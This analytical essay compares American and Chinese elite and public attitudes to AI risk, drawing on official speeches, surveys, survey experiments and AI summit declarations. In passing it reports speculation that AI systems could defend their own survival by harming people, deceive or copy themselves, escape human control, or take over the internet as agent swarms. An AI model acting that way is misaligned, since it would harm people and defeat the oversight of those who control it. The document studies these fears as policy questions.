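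"Controllability" is a much older theme in Chinese AI policy. It can mean political control, protection from hackers, or a preference for technology made in China. Arcesati thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems that misbehave, but she isn't sure that Chinese leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's aims match what people intend. The day before the speech, the party's main theory journal published an essay that seemed to define human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgement and power.

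MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many earlier warnings from other Chinese officials. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, so it had a reason to pick the most encouraging statements. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to stop it at critical moments. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that AI could be "Ali Baba's treasure cave" or "Pandora's Box". He also warned of a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore.

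Ding's speech is weaker evidence of fear than it first appears. He expected the gray rhino to come from "reckless competition among countries", and China was behind in that competition while the United States restricted its supply of chips. A country in that position would benefit from less competition whether or not it feared AI. Xi also followed his warning and call for human control immediately by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials often describe American export controls.

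### Safety from what?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials also use it for political security. A 2024 Chinese technical standard shows how broad the term can be. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes the standard's list of harmful content, which includes incitement to subvert state power and damage to the nation's image. If a user makes three forbidden requests in a row, or five in a day, the company must suspend their service. The standard also calls for caution with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves.

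For years, China's leaders put the political risks of AI first. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the government's early priority as "content security", which meant keeping AI from undermining the party's control of information. China's 2023 rules on generative AI required safety evaluations, but these mainly covered politically sensitive answers.

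An American negotiator and a Chinese one could therefore agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and mean different things by it. Chinese officials would consider it a safety failure if a model accurately described the 1989 Tiananmen massacre, while American officials would not. Still, the two meanings overlap. The Chinese Communist Party wants to control everything important, so it has reason to fear machines that nobody controls, whether or not it accepts Western theories about superintelligence.

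### The scientists behind China's AI safety association

Some leading Chinese scientists fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves. "If we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated," he said. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet, co-wrote an article in *Science* about how people could irreversibly lose control of AI.

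All three helped build the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris AI summit. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, presented it as China's equivalent of the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and other countries had set up.

CnAISDA was much smaller than the British institute, which had more than 100 staff, an annual budget of £50 million and a programme for testing advanced models. It linked existing universities and research centres and appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget. Its website was only in English. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name but after it in its Chinese name. Fu said the government supported it, but Singer and colleagues couldn't establish which part of the government did so or what the support was. They judged that the scientists' fears were genuine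 and that the government mostly wanted a place in international discussions.

Past disasters are almost absent from their account of how these fears developed. A small group of Chinese technical experts began to worry in the late 2010s. In 2023, some of China's best-known researchers signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, published by an American non-profit, and others attended Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park. These researchers then adapted foreign ideas to Chinese politics. Fear seems to have spread among specialists who read each other's papers and met at the same conferences, which a theory of national risk cultures would not predict.

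Experts in both countries compare AI to nuclear technology. Ya-Qin Zhang, who directs an AI institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, said that perhaps it would have been best never to discover uranium. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Elon Musk thinks human-level AI is a greater danger than nuclear weapons.

China's leaders may have begun to listen to warnings about AI. In April 2025 the Politburo held a study session on AI, and the official summary mentioned "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Xi listed almost the same measures in Shanghai fifteen months later.

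### Trump's fear of losing

Trump argues that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States, according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reports that he also said "very negative forces" were exaggerating the dangers. But his main argument does not depend on AI being safe. It assumes that China would not slow down if America did, and that whoever is ahead will gain a lasting advantage. Someone who believes both could oppose any limit on American companies even if they greatly feared AI.

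The first assumption is questionable, because Chinese officials have repeatedly said they want common rules. They might not follow them, though, or might want only rules that suit them.

The official American position also changed with the presidency, too quickly for a shift in American culture to be the cause. Joe Biden issued an order on AI safety in 2023, and Trump revoked it within hours of taking office in January 2025. The next month his vice president, JD Vance, said in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

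### Why do AI company leaders ask for a slowdown?

The most alarming warnings from American elites come from people who build AI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an essay on the "real danger" of superhuman AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) summarised as a risk of damage to civilisation. But he thought at the time that a slowdown by companies in democracies would achieve little, because authoritarian countries would continue developing AI.

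By September, Amodei had changed his mind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, and that companies had to slow down so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He named loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as the main risks. He also warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers agreed to slow down.

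Musk posted that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told his employees that the company was considering a slowdown. Employees of several American AI companies had taken a milder position in July, when they signed a statement that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, is wary of such appeals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to go public, amid talk of a potential $30 trillion market. The leader in a race loses less than its rivals if everybody has to slow down.

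That is a good reason not to let Amodei write the rules, but it doesn't show that he is pretending. He helped to write a paper on AI's risks in 2016, years before he had a company to protect. His essay also had an obvious cost for a firm about to seek investors, since AI stocks fell sharply on the next trading day. In November he followed the essay with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps by Anthropic. Binding rules would restrict Anthropic as well as other companies, though the cost to Anthropic would depend on the details.

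### How did Beijing respond to Amodei's essay?

Amodei also proposed that the United States stop selling China powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them, and crack down on smuggling and on Chinese use of data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger, but also that "global pacing will require cooperation with China".

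A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook".

Anthropic had explained the reasoning behind Amodei's position in an earlier policy paper, arguing that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and that this lead would help their safety talks with Chinese experts. Americans with a comfortable lead could take the time to be careful. But under this plan, China would have to cooperate while accepting second place. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told Castillo and Chan that Beijing would naturally ask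 what cooperation on safety looks like if America is also cutting off China's access to computing power.

The Global Times argued that excluding China would make AI more likely to escape human control. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to manage AI's risks, and a former ambassador to Washington, Cui Tiankai, spoke of "a growing need" for cooperation. In public, the two sides described the danger in similar ways but disagreed about whose behaviour was causing it.

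### Do experts in the two countries have the same fears?

Wasil and Durgin compared public statements by scientists, officials and company leaders in China and the United States, and found people in both countries who worried about AI that improves itself explosively or escapes human control. They searched for the Chinese terms for "existential risk" and "alignment", among others, and searched American statements in a similar way. They favoured speakers who were influential or likely to advise governments.

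Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, so they were unlikely to find anything else. Their study shows that some prominent people in China fear such risks, which some Americans doubt. It can't show how common these fears are or which country has more of them, and Wasil and Durgin say that they did not try to be systematic. Their American evidence includes Senate testimony by Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

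The Chinese examples are more surprising than the American ones. In 2020, for example, Fang Binxing, a computer scientist often called the father of China's internet censorship system, wrote that AI systems might come to defend their own "right to survive" and harm people to protect themselves. The main difference Wasil and Durgin found between the two countries was how much Chinese documents discuss forbidden political content. The American senators they quote were more concerned about terrorists and foreign enemies using AI to make weapons.

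### What do China's elite students think?

Surveys of Chinese leaders don't exist, so a survey of people who may become leaders is a useful substitute. In April 2024, Nick Corvino and Boshen Li questioned 1,028 students, about half from Tsinghua and half from Peking University, China's two most prestigious universities. *Survey* (2024) found that 80% expected AI to do more good than harm, while only 7% disagreed.

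They compared their results with American polls, mostly from 2023:

| Question | Chinese elite students | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Supports a pause of at least six months in developing large AI systems | 35% | 51–61% |
| AI could threaten the human race | 17% | 44% |
| AI will become more intelligent than people | 50% | 67% |
| The government should regulate AI | 85% | 55–82% |
| Worries little or not at all about AI's effects on daily life | 49% | 72% |

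The students were less worried than Americans about extinction but not about daily life, though the last comparison is difficult because a fifth of the students gave a neutral or uncertain answer. Several other questions were also worded differently in the two countries. Some of the gaps may come from age and education, since the comparison is between students at two elite universities and a whole adult population.

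The students also ranked AI lowest in a list of possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Americans had also put AI last in a nearly identical poll, so the ranking does not show a distinctively Chinese lack of concern. It also does not mean the students had no fear of AI, because when they chose the most worrying risk from AI itself, the threat to human existence received the second-highest number of first choices.

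About 61% disagreed with the statement that AI "will be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States", and 26% agreed. (The published summary misprints the 61% as 7%, and the 85% who wanted regulation as 31%.) Most of the 61% presumably think cooperation is necessary for safe AI, though a few may think AI will be unsafe with or without it.

The sample has other weaknesses. Corvino and Li recruited students through each university's private online forum, so the respondents were all forum users who volunteered. They were paid small sums through WeChat, China's main messaging app, which meant collecting their WeChat IDs. The answers were supposed to be anonymous, but a cautious student might not have believed that. The majorities for regulation and for cooperation with America both match the Chinese government's position.

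### Does China's quiet debate mean that people agree?

Yaqiu Wang, a human rights researcher, argues in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (2026) that outsiders misread China's calm about AI and that it comes from "control, not consent". Censors have removed articles asking whether China is becoming an "AI island" and warning that AI will lower the quality of creative work. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, criticised facial recognition in Beijing's subway and later warned about state surveillance. The authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account.

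Wang argues more broadly that unions, parents' groups, environmentalists and digital rights lawyers in the United States turn private complaints about AI into lawsuits and campaigns. Since 2012, Xi's government has crushed independent groups that might do the same in China. Chinese company founders are careful too, because they saw Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, vanish from public view after he criticised financial regulators.

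This explains well why China has no visible movement against AI, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese people are secretly afraid of it. Wang herself accepts that many people in China readily use AI tools that are cheap and useful, and that the public can discuss scams and job losses within limits.

Much of the optimism is probably real. Indians and Nigerians, who can criticise their governments far more freely, are also hopeful about AI, so people in fast-growing or poorer countries can give hopeful answers without censorship. The students in Corvino and Li's survey chose surveillance and loss of privacy as their greatest concern about AI. That is a sensitive subject in China, and people repeating the official line would probably have picked something safer, though some students may have been thinking of surveillance by companies rather than the police.

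Two findings support Wang's view. Chinese students abroad trusted AI managers less than Japanese and South Korean students did, and people in more democratic countries tend to be less enthusiastic about AI.

Censorship can affect a survey by leading people to hide their real opinions. It can also lead them to hold a favourable opinion sincerely because they have rarely heard a critical one, and that optimism might fade if the press were freer.

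A researcher could measure the first effect with a list experiment. Half the respondents would see four harmless statements, and the other half would see the same four plus "AI will do more harm than good". Everyone would report only how many statements they agree with, so no one would have to admit agreeing with the extra one. If the averages were 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group must agree with it. If only 10% agreed when asked directly, roughly 20% would be hiding their opinion.

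Even if the optimism is sincere, public opinion has less influence on AI policy in China than in a democracy. The government responds to some complaints, for instance by restricting chatbots that encourage emotional dependence, but it chooses which complaints to act on. The risk culture hypothesis depends on public fears shaping the fears of elites, and this link is therefore weakest in one of the two countries that matter most.

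### Do these fears come from history?

There is plenty of evidence that China's Communist Party wants to prevent disorder, including the lists of forbidden content in its AI standards. A popular explanation of Chinese caution traces this fear of disorder to the civil wars of the early twentieth century and the Cultural Revolution, the violent political upheaval of 1966 to 1976. That historical cause is conjecture, since any government that rules without competitive elections has an interest in suppressing calls for its overthrow, whether or not its country has had a civil war.

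Fear of technological backwardness is better documented. China's 2017 AI plan set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. *China calls for global AI cooperation*, a news report from July 2025, quotes Premier Li Qiang's warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. In the same speech, he complained about chip shortages. Xi spoke in Shanghai of preventing "new historical injustice in AI".

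American chip restrictions are reason enough for a Chinese leader to fear falling behind, even without the memory of the nineteenth century, when foreign powers with better weapons repeatedly defeated China. Many people trace the fear to those defeats, and Xi's phrase about historical injustice may allude to them. But they don't explain why China's leaders began to talk more about safety when they did. Xiaomeng Lu, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told DigiChina that officials treated the safety of advanced models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged, and took it more seriously as those models approached the frontier.

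The Cold War is the usual historical explanation for American leaders' fears about AI. Rivalry with China strongly influences American AI policy. Chhabra (2025), a former Biden official who went to work for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Chinese Communist Party wants "run-the-table dominance" in the most important technologies. American officials spoke in similar terms about the Soviet Union and also followed a policy of containment, which now means denying China advanced chips and expertise.

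However, Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes more recent causes. Biden's government adopted containment partly because people around it expected human-level AI to arrive and give the first country to build it an irreversible advantage. Some companies also benefited from the rivalry. Palantir won military contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI won one worth $249 million.

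People can also use the Cold War to argue for either racing or cooperating on AI. In 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yao, pointed out that Soviet and American cooperation had helped to prevent a nuclear catastrophe, and called for the same over AI. Trump's supporters can instead cite the arms race that America won. We therefore can't predict from this history whether a government will race or cooperate.

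### Fear or diplomacy?

An official who wants to influence foreigners has reason to warn about AI in public whether or not he fears it. One way to judge whether a warning is sincere is to check whether the same people repeat it to audiences at home, which gains them no influence abroad. Chinese warnings do fairly well on that test. The party called for a system to supervise AI safety in its main economic plan of July 2024, and discussed AI's dangers at the Politburo session the next year. Xi also spent more time than usual on AI safety at a national science conference a few days before his speech in Shanghai.

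Chinese policy is less convincing evidence that the country's leaders fear losing control of AI. Lu notes that the government still places only modest requirements on developers of general-purpose models. Xi also promised to keep supporting open-source AI, which lets anyone download a model and run it. Developers can't take back a model once people have downloaded it, so a leader who was deeply worried about loss of control might hesitate to support this. Fu Ying, however, argues that openness makes flaws easier to find. Openness also wins Chinese companies users around the world, especially in countries that can't afford the best American models.

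Lu thinks that China has a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that it shares their concerns, and leaves open whether the change is strategic. A mixture of conviction and strategy seems most likely. Chinese leaders can believe that AI may become uncontrollable and also notice that saying so makes their country look responsible while Trump is dismissing the danger. American company leaders can also believe that AI may become uncontrollable, and notice that export controls would hold back their Chinese competitors.

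Actions that require giving something up are better evidence of fear than speeches. In September 2026, OpenAI delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen its safeguards and meet a cybersecurity threshold, while its rivals were ahead. Reports in the summer of 2026 suggested that China might restrict foreign access to some of its open models, which would make Chinese companies less popular abroad. But Arcesati warned that such restrictions would be hard to interpret, because Beijing might be worried about dangerous AI or only about giving away its technology.

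## Does public fear of AI become support for international rules?

People who fear AI may want a treaty to restrain it, but they may also want their own army to have it first. Recent surveys contain evidence of both reactions, so public fear doesn't necessarily push a government towards an agreement.

### An experiment in seven countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a conjoint experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied randomly in their aim (strengthening people's safety or innovation), who would write the rules (governments or technology companies), and whether the rules would be national or international.

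The results are marginal means, which measure how often people chose proposals with a given feature, averaged over everything else that varied. Because people had to choose one proposal from each pair, 50% means the feature made no difference. Across all seven countries, people chose about 56% of the proposals that aimed at safety and 44% of those that aimed at innovation.

These two figures understate the preference a little, because in three pairs out of seven both proposals had the same aim, which pulls the figures towards 50%. When one proposal offered safety and the other innovation, people chose safety about 61% of the time.

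The other preferences were much weaker. People favoured governments over companies, and international rules over national ones, by about 3 points each. In a direct choice, an international proposal beat a national one about 53% of the time. Whichever proposal came first on the screen won 56% of the time. Because the order was random, this advantage doesn't bias the results, but it suggests that many people have no firm view about whether AI rules should be international.

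The table shows each country's gaps in percentage points. A negative figure means people preferred the opposite, and "n.s." means the gap is not statistically significant.

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 (n.s.) |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 (n.s.) | 7.0 |
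| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 (n.s.) | 1.6 (n.s.) | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 (n.s.) | 10.5 | −4.0 |

The Chinese sample was large enough to estimate the preference for safety fairly precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 2.7 points, so even if the preference is real, it is tiny compared with the British one. The Indian figure is less certain because the survey reached few Indians with little schooling and compensated by counting some of them as heavily as 17 average respondents. Without such weighting, the preference for safety is statistically significant in both China and India.

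Chinese respondents' average support for regulating AI was 5.6 on a seven-point scale, the highest of the seven countries, though they also rated every proposal higher than respondents elsewhere did. They slightly preferred national rules. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that Chinese respondents would choose a proposal for safety rules written by governments about 58% of the time if the rules were national and 54% if they were international. The international version would also be chosen more than half the time in the United States (60%) and in Britain and Germany (about 65%).

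Respondents gave up nothing by choosing international rules, though. The proposals didn't mention inspectors, higher prices or the possibility that another country would cheat.

### What does fear change?

People who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly preferred safety over innovation. So did people who found its consequences unpredictable or expected it to harm them personally. But perceived risk made little difference to whether people wanted national or international rules.

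The survey also asked whether people's country should work with others on global problems even if this reduced its sovereignty. Those who agreed preferred international AI rules, while those who disagreed had almost no preference. The internationalists were also very slightly less afraid of AI, with a correlation of −0.09 between internationalism and perceived risk.

Comparing countries gives a similar impression. Pew's 2025 survey of concern about AI also covered all the countries except China. Of these six publics, Americans were the most concerned and the only ones with no clear preference for international rules. Indians were far less concerned, but only South Africans preferred international rules more strongly. Six countries are too few to establish a pattern, but these six don't support the idea that a more worried public wants more international cooperation.

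People can become more or less internationalist without any news about AI. Global Nation's *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (2026), based on a yearly poll of 22,000 people in 31 countries, reported that public support for international cooperation had risen after several years of decline. If the experiment's findings hold, such a rise could build more support for an AI treaty than a scare about AI would.

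The preference for international rules was strongest for AI in warfare, at 5 points, compared with about 2 points each for the workplace and policing. This makes sense because a country's laws can protect its own workers but can't control a foreign army. However, Chinese respondents strongly preferred national rules for warfare, and Americans had no clear preference.

### Do elites want something different?

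Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, high income and a managerial or professional job, with 6,446 respondents who had none of these characteristics. Respondents did not need any influence over AI policy to count as elite. The elite group's preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker and its preference for government authority was 8.6 points stronger. The two groups did not differ significantly on international rules.

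Differences between countries may explain part of this gap. People with high incomes made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only about 13% of the British, German and American ones. The elite group therefore probably overrepresents India and China, where respondents cared least about safety. Chinese respondents also had by far the strongest preference for government authority. Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention adjusting the comparison for country.

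If the gap is real, a government made up of well-off professionals would tend to value safety less than its voters do, even before companies lobby it or rivals threaten it.

### Polls on treaties and pauses

In *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv give early results from a larger experiment on international agreements. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 45,135 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. The agreements varied in how many countries joined (40 to 160), who wrote them, how they would be enforced and which danger they covered.

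People's strongest preference was for agreements with many members. In every country, they preferred an agreement written by the UN to one written by the United States, China, the EU, or India and Brazil together. They also preferred some enforcement to none. That is encouraging for anyone who wants more than a declaration, but enforcement is easy to support in the abstract, when people may be thinking of other countries' laboratories.

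Autonomous weapons and job losses were people's most common top concerns, yet agreements to protect personal data were the most popular. Gallego and colleagues aren't sure why, but suggest that people may expect rules on data to work better. If so, people may be less willing to support a treaty on a frightening danger than on a milder one they think governments can control.

An earlier UK government survey asked people in several countries whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Agreement ranged from 40% in Germany to 56% in South Korea, and no more than 13% disagreed in any country. South Koreans were the least concerned about AI in Pew's survey. The two surveys asked different questions in different years, but a person can be relaxed about chatbots and still want governments to prevent a catastrophe. People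 who call the risk a global priority also might not support a treaty.

Slowing AI down would demand a greater sacrifice. The 2026 Public First poll found majority support for a pause on AI development in nearly every country it covered, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*. But China is not among the 15 countries GZERO Media lists for the poll. The only comparable Chinese figure comes from the survey of students at two elite universities, in which 35% supported a pause of at least six months.

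Support for a pause may also depend on which other countries pause. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reported that in 11 of the 15 countries, a clear majority thought China was already ahead of the United States in AI. Some people who want a worldwide pause would presumably change their minds if China did not pause.

### Why would people who fear AI want their army to use it?

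In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to let the military use it. Between January and March 2026, they surveyed 9,000 people in the United States, China, Taiwan, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units with no human involved.

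The system that kills without human involvement was the least popular use in every country, but its average rating fell below the midpoint of the seven-point scale only in the United Kingdom. Differences between countries accounted for about 5% of the variation in overall support, close to the 6% in the invented example of countries A and B.

Contrary to the prediction, people who saw more risk in AI were more supportive of military AI. Each extra point of perceived risk went with 0.10 points more support. The risks were job losses, losing control over our lives, political manipulation and threats to humanity's existence. The same link appeared for the system that kills without human involvement when it was analyzed separately.

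The 0.10 compares people who expect the same benefits from AI, so it doesn't mean that the people who fear AI most are the strongest supporters of military AI. Expected benefits mattered more than four times as much (0.45). If Anna rates AI's risks one point higher than Ben does but its benefits half a point lower, the model would predict that her support is 0.10 higher because of the risks and about 0.23 lower because of the benefits. Overall, she would support military AI less than Ben.

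Jungherr and colleagues offer several explanations for the positive link. One is a security dilemma, in which each country arms to protect itself and makes the others feel less safe. People may fear AI because it is powerful, expect other countries to build it anyway, and conclude that their own country needs it too. Another is that a high risk score just means a person thinks AI is important. A third is that people who know more about AI may see both more benefits and more dangers in it.

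The survey can't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict that people who give high risk scores will be more supportive. It measured everything at one time and had no questions about whether people expected rival countries to build military AI or how closely they followed the subject.

Other results give conflicting evidence about the security dilemma. People who distrusted Russia were more supportive of military AI in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, as one would expect if they wanted it for protection. But trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, even in Taiwan. The link between perceived risk and support was also fairly similar in all nine countries, whereas a security dilemma should make it stronger in Taiwan and Finland, which have threatening neighbours, than in Spain.

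Another possible explanation is that some people tend to choose high numbers, as Sjöberg's Californians seem to have done. Jungherr and colleagues also predicted that people with more confidence in international rules would be less supportive of military AI, but they were more supportive, again by 0.10. A tendency to choose high numbers would make both predictions wrong in the same direction. The analysis controls for several other scales with the same format, which should remove some of the problem but perhaps not all of it.

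If the result about international rules is real, many people see no conflict between cooperating and arming. A Finn who supports NATO, for example, may well want both.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

A treaty requires people to rely on foreign governments, and many people don't trust them. Poushter and colleagues asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted the EU, the United States and China to regulate AI effectively. Across those countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

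Trust varied widely around these averages. Most people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, and more people in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia trusted China than distrusted it. Only 13% of Americans and 7% of Japanese trusted China. Americans trusted the EU (43%) about as much as their own country (44%).

People who were mainly concerned about AI generally had less trust in the EU, the United States and China to regulate it than people who were mainly excited. In Greece, 30% of the concerned trusted the EU, compared with 62% of the excited. In Brazil the figures for the United States were 30% and 58%, and in Mexico those for China were 32% and 56%. Distrust of regulators may cause some of the fear. Either way, the people with the most reason to want an AI treaty are those who least trust the governments that would have to carry it out.

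*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025) reports parallel surveys of Americans and Chinese. Both groups trusted their own government most and the rival government least. People who thought AI was good for society, or who supported international cooperation in general, were more trusting, even of the rival. So trust in foreigners seems to go with hope about AI more than with fear of it.

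Americans may trust their own government most, but in a survey cited by Stanford HAI, only 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed.

### When does fear favour a treaty?

The effect of public fear probably depends on whether people fear the technology or the country that might use it. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) come closest to separating these fears in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, though only for the United States. They surveyed 2,000 American adults for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in the spring of 2025. On a ten-point scale, 78% rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher, and 72% rated their concern about China leading the world in AI at 6 or higher.

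Sargent and colleagues also asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. "None of the above" was the most popular answer. More than half of those who picked another answer chose a multinational or public-private partnership. Sargent and colleagues treat both choices as evidence that Americans like collaborative oversight, but a public-private partnership could involve only American organizations.

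For each extra point in how important respondents rated monitoring AI, their odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above" were about 23% higher. Each extra point of concern about China went with about 14% higher odds of choosing the US government and 11% higher odds of choosing private firms, but had no clear link with choosing a multinational partnership. Wanting AI monitored isn't quite the same as fearing it, but these results fit the idea that people who fear the technology prefer to share control of it, while those who fear a rival prefer to keep control.

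In an invented example, two rival countries are deciding whether to give their armies a dangerous kind of AI. Each army that adopts it causes accidents that do 20 points of harm to each country. A country that goes without while its rival adopts the AI suffers another 50 points because it is defenceless. If the chance that the rival adopts it is *q*, a country's expected harm is 70*q* if it goes without and 20 + 20*q* if it adopts, so going without is better if *q* is below 40%.

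| What people believe | Harm from each army's accidents | Harm from being defenceless | Going without is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 20 | 50 | 40% |
| Accidents would be twice as bad | 40 | 50 | 80% |
| Being defenceless would be twice as bad | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| Both would be twice as bad | 40 | 100 | 40% |

People should be more willing to accept a ban if they come to fear accidents more, but less willing if they come to fear a rival country more. If they decide that AI is more powerful than they thought, both harms grow and their willingness doesn't change, though much more is at stake. Most surveys ask about AI's dangers in general and so mix the two fears, which might be why perceived risk is such a weak predictor of support for international rules.

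Americans probably see *q* as high, since few of them trust China. Brazilians and South Africans have no AI rival to fear, so they have less reason to worry about being defenceless. This would explain why they favour international rules while Americans are indifferent. But their countries also have no leading AI companies for a treaty to restrict, which would explain it just as well.

An experiment could test this. Researchers would tell some Americans that China had agreed to let inspectors into its AI laboratories and tell others that it had refused, and do the same in China with the countries reversed. They would ask everyone whether they support a treaty and whether they support military AI. If the security dilemma explanation is right, the people who fear AI most should favour the treaty when the rival has agreed and military AI when it has refused. If the news makes no difference to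 them, their high ratings of AI risk probably just mean that they think AI is important.

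## What have governments agreed on AI safety, and does risk culture predict it?

Governments have issued four summit declarations on AI since 2023, and in 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. None of these agreements requires anyone to stop building any AI system. The United States and Britain changed their positions substantially between summits. This suggests that national risk cultures don't decide who signs, since they are supposed to last for decades.

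### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" if people misuse or lose control of them. Signatories promised to identify shared risks, study them together and develop their own policies, which could differ by country. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, which did not include China, agreed with AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

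At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ten countries and the EU promised to link their AI safety institutes. Twenty-seven countries and the EU also signed a ministers' statement, promising to work out when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra safeguards. One example was a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. China sent officials but signed neither text.

Sixteen companies made a more specific promise in Seoul. They said they would publish the level of risk they considered intolerable, and would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. One of them, the Chinese company Zhipu, accepted a stricter commitment than its government did.

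In Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that covered safety as one subject among many. The United States and Britain refused to sign, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government said the statement didn't adequately address national security or explain clearly enough how global governance would work. Britain's refusal was therefore not a sign of low concern.

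Almost 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. It calls for trustworthy AI and lists voluntary projects. Because it imposes no obligations, the United States could endorse it even though Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the same summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI.

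The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of conferences on military AI in 2023. The United States endorsed a "blueprint for action" at the 2024 conference in Seoul, but China did not. At the February 2026 conference in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration, and neither the United States nor China signed it.

| Text | United States | Britain | China |
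|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Seoul blueprint on military AI, September 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| A Coruña declaration on military AI, February 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States and China made the same choice on three of these six texts, about as many as if each had chosen at random.

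The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty. It mainly concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and countries don't have to apply it to national security. The United States signed it under Biden but has not ratified it.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022, but China had not.

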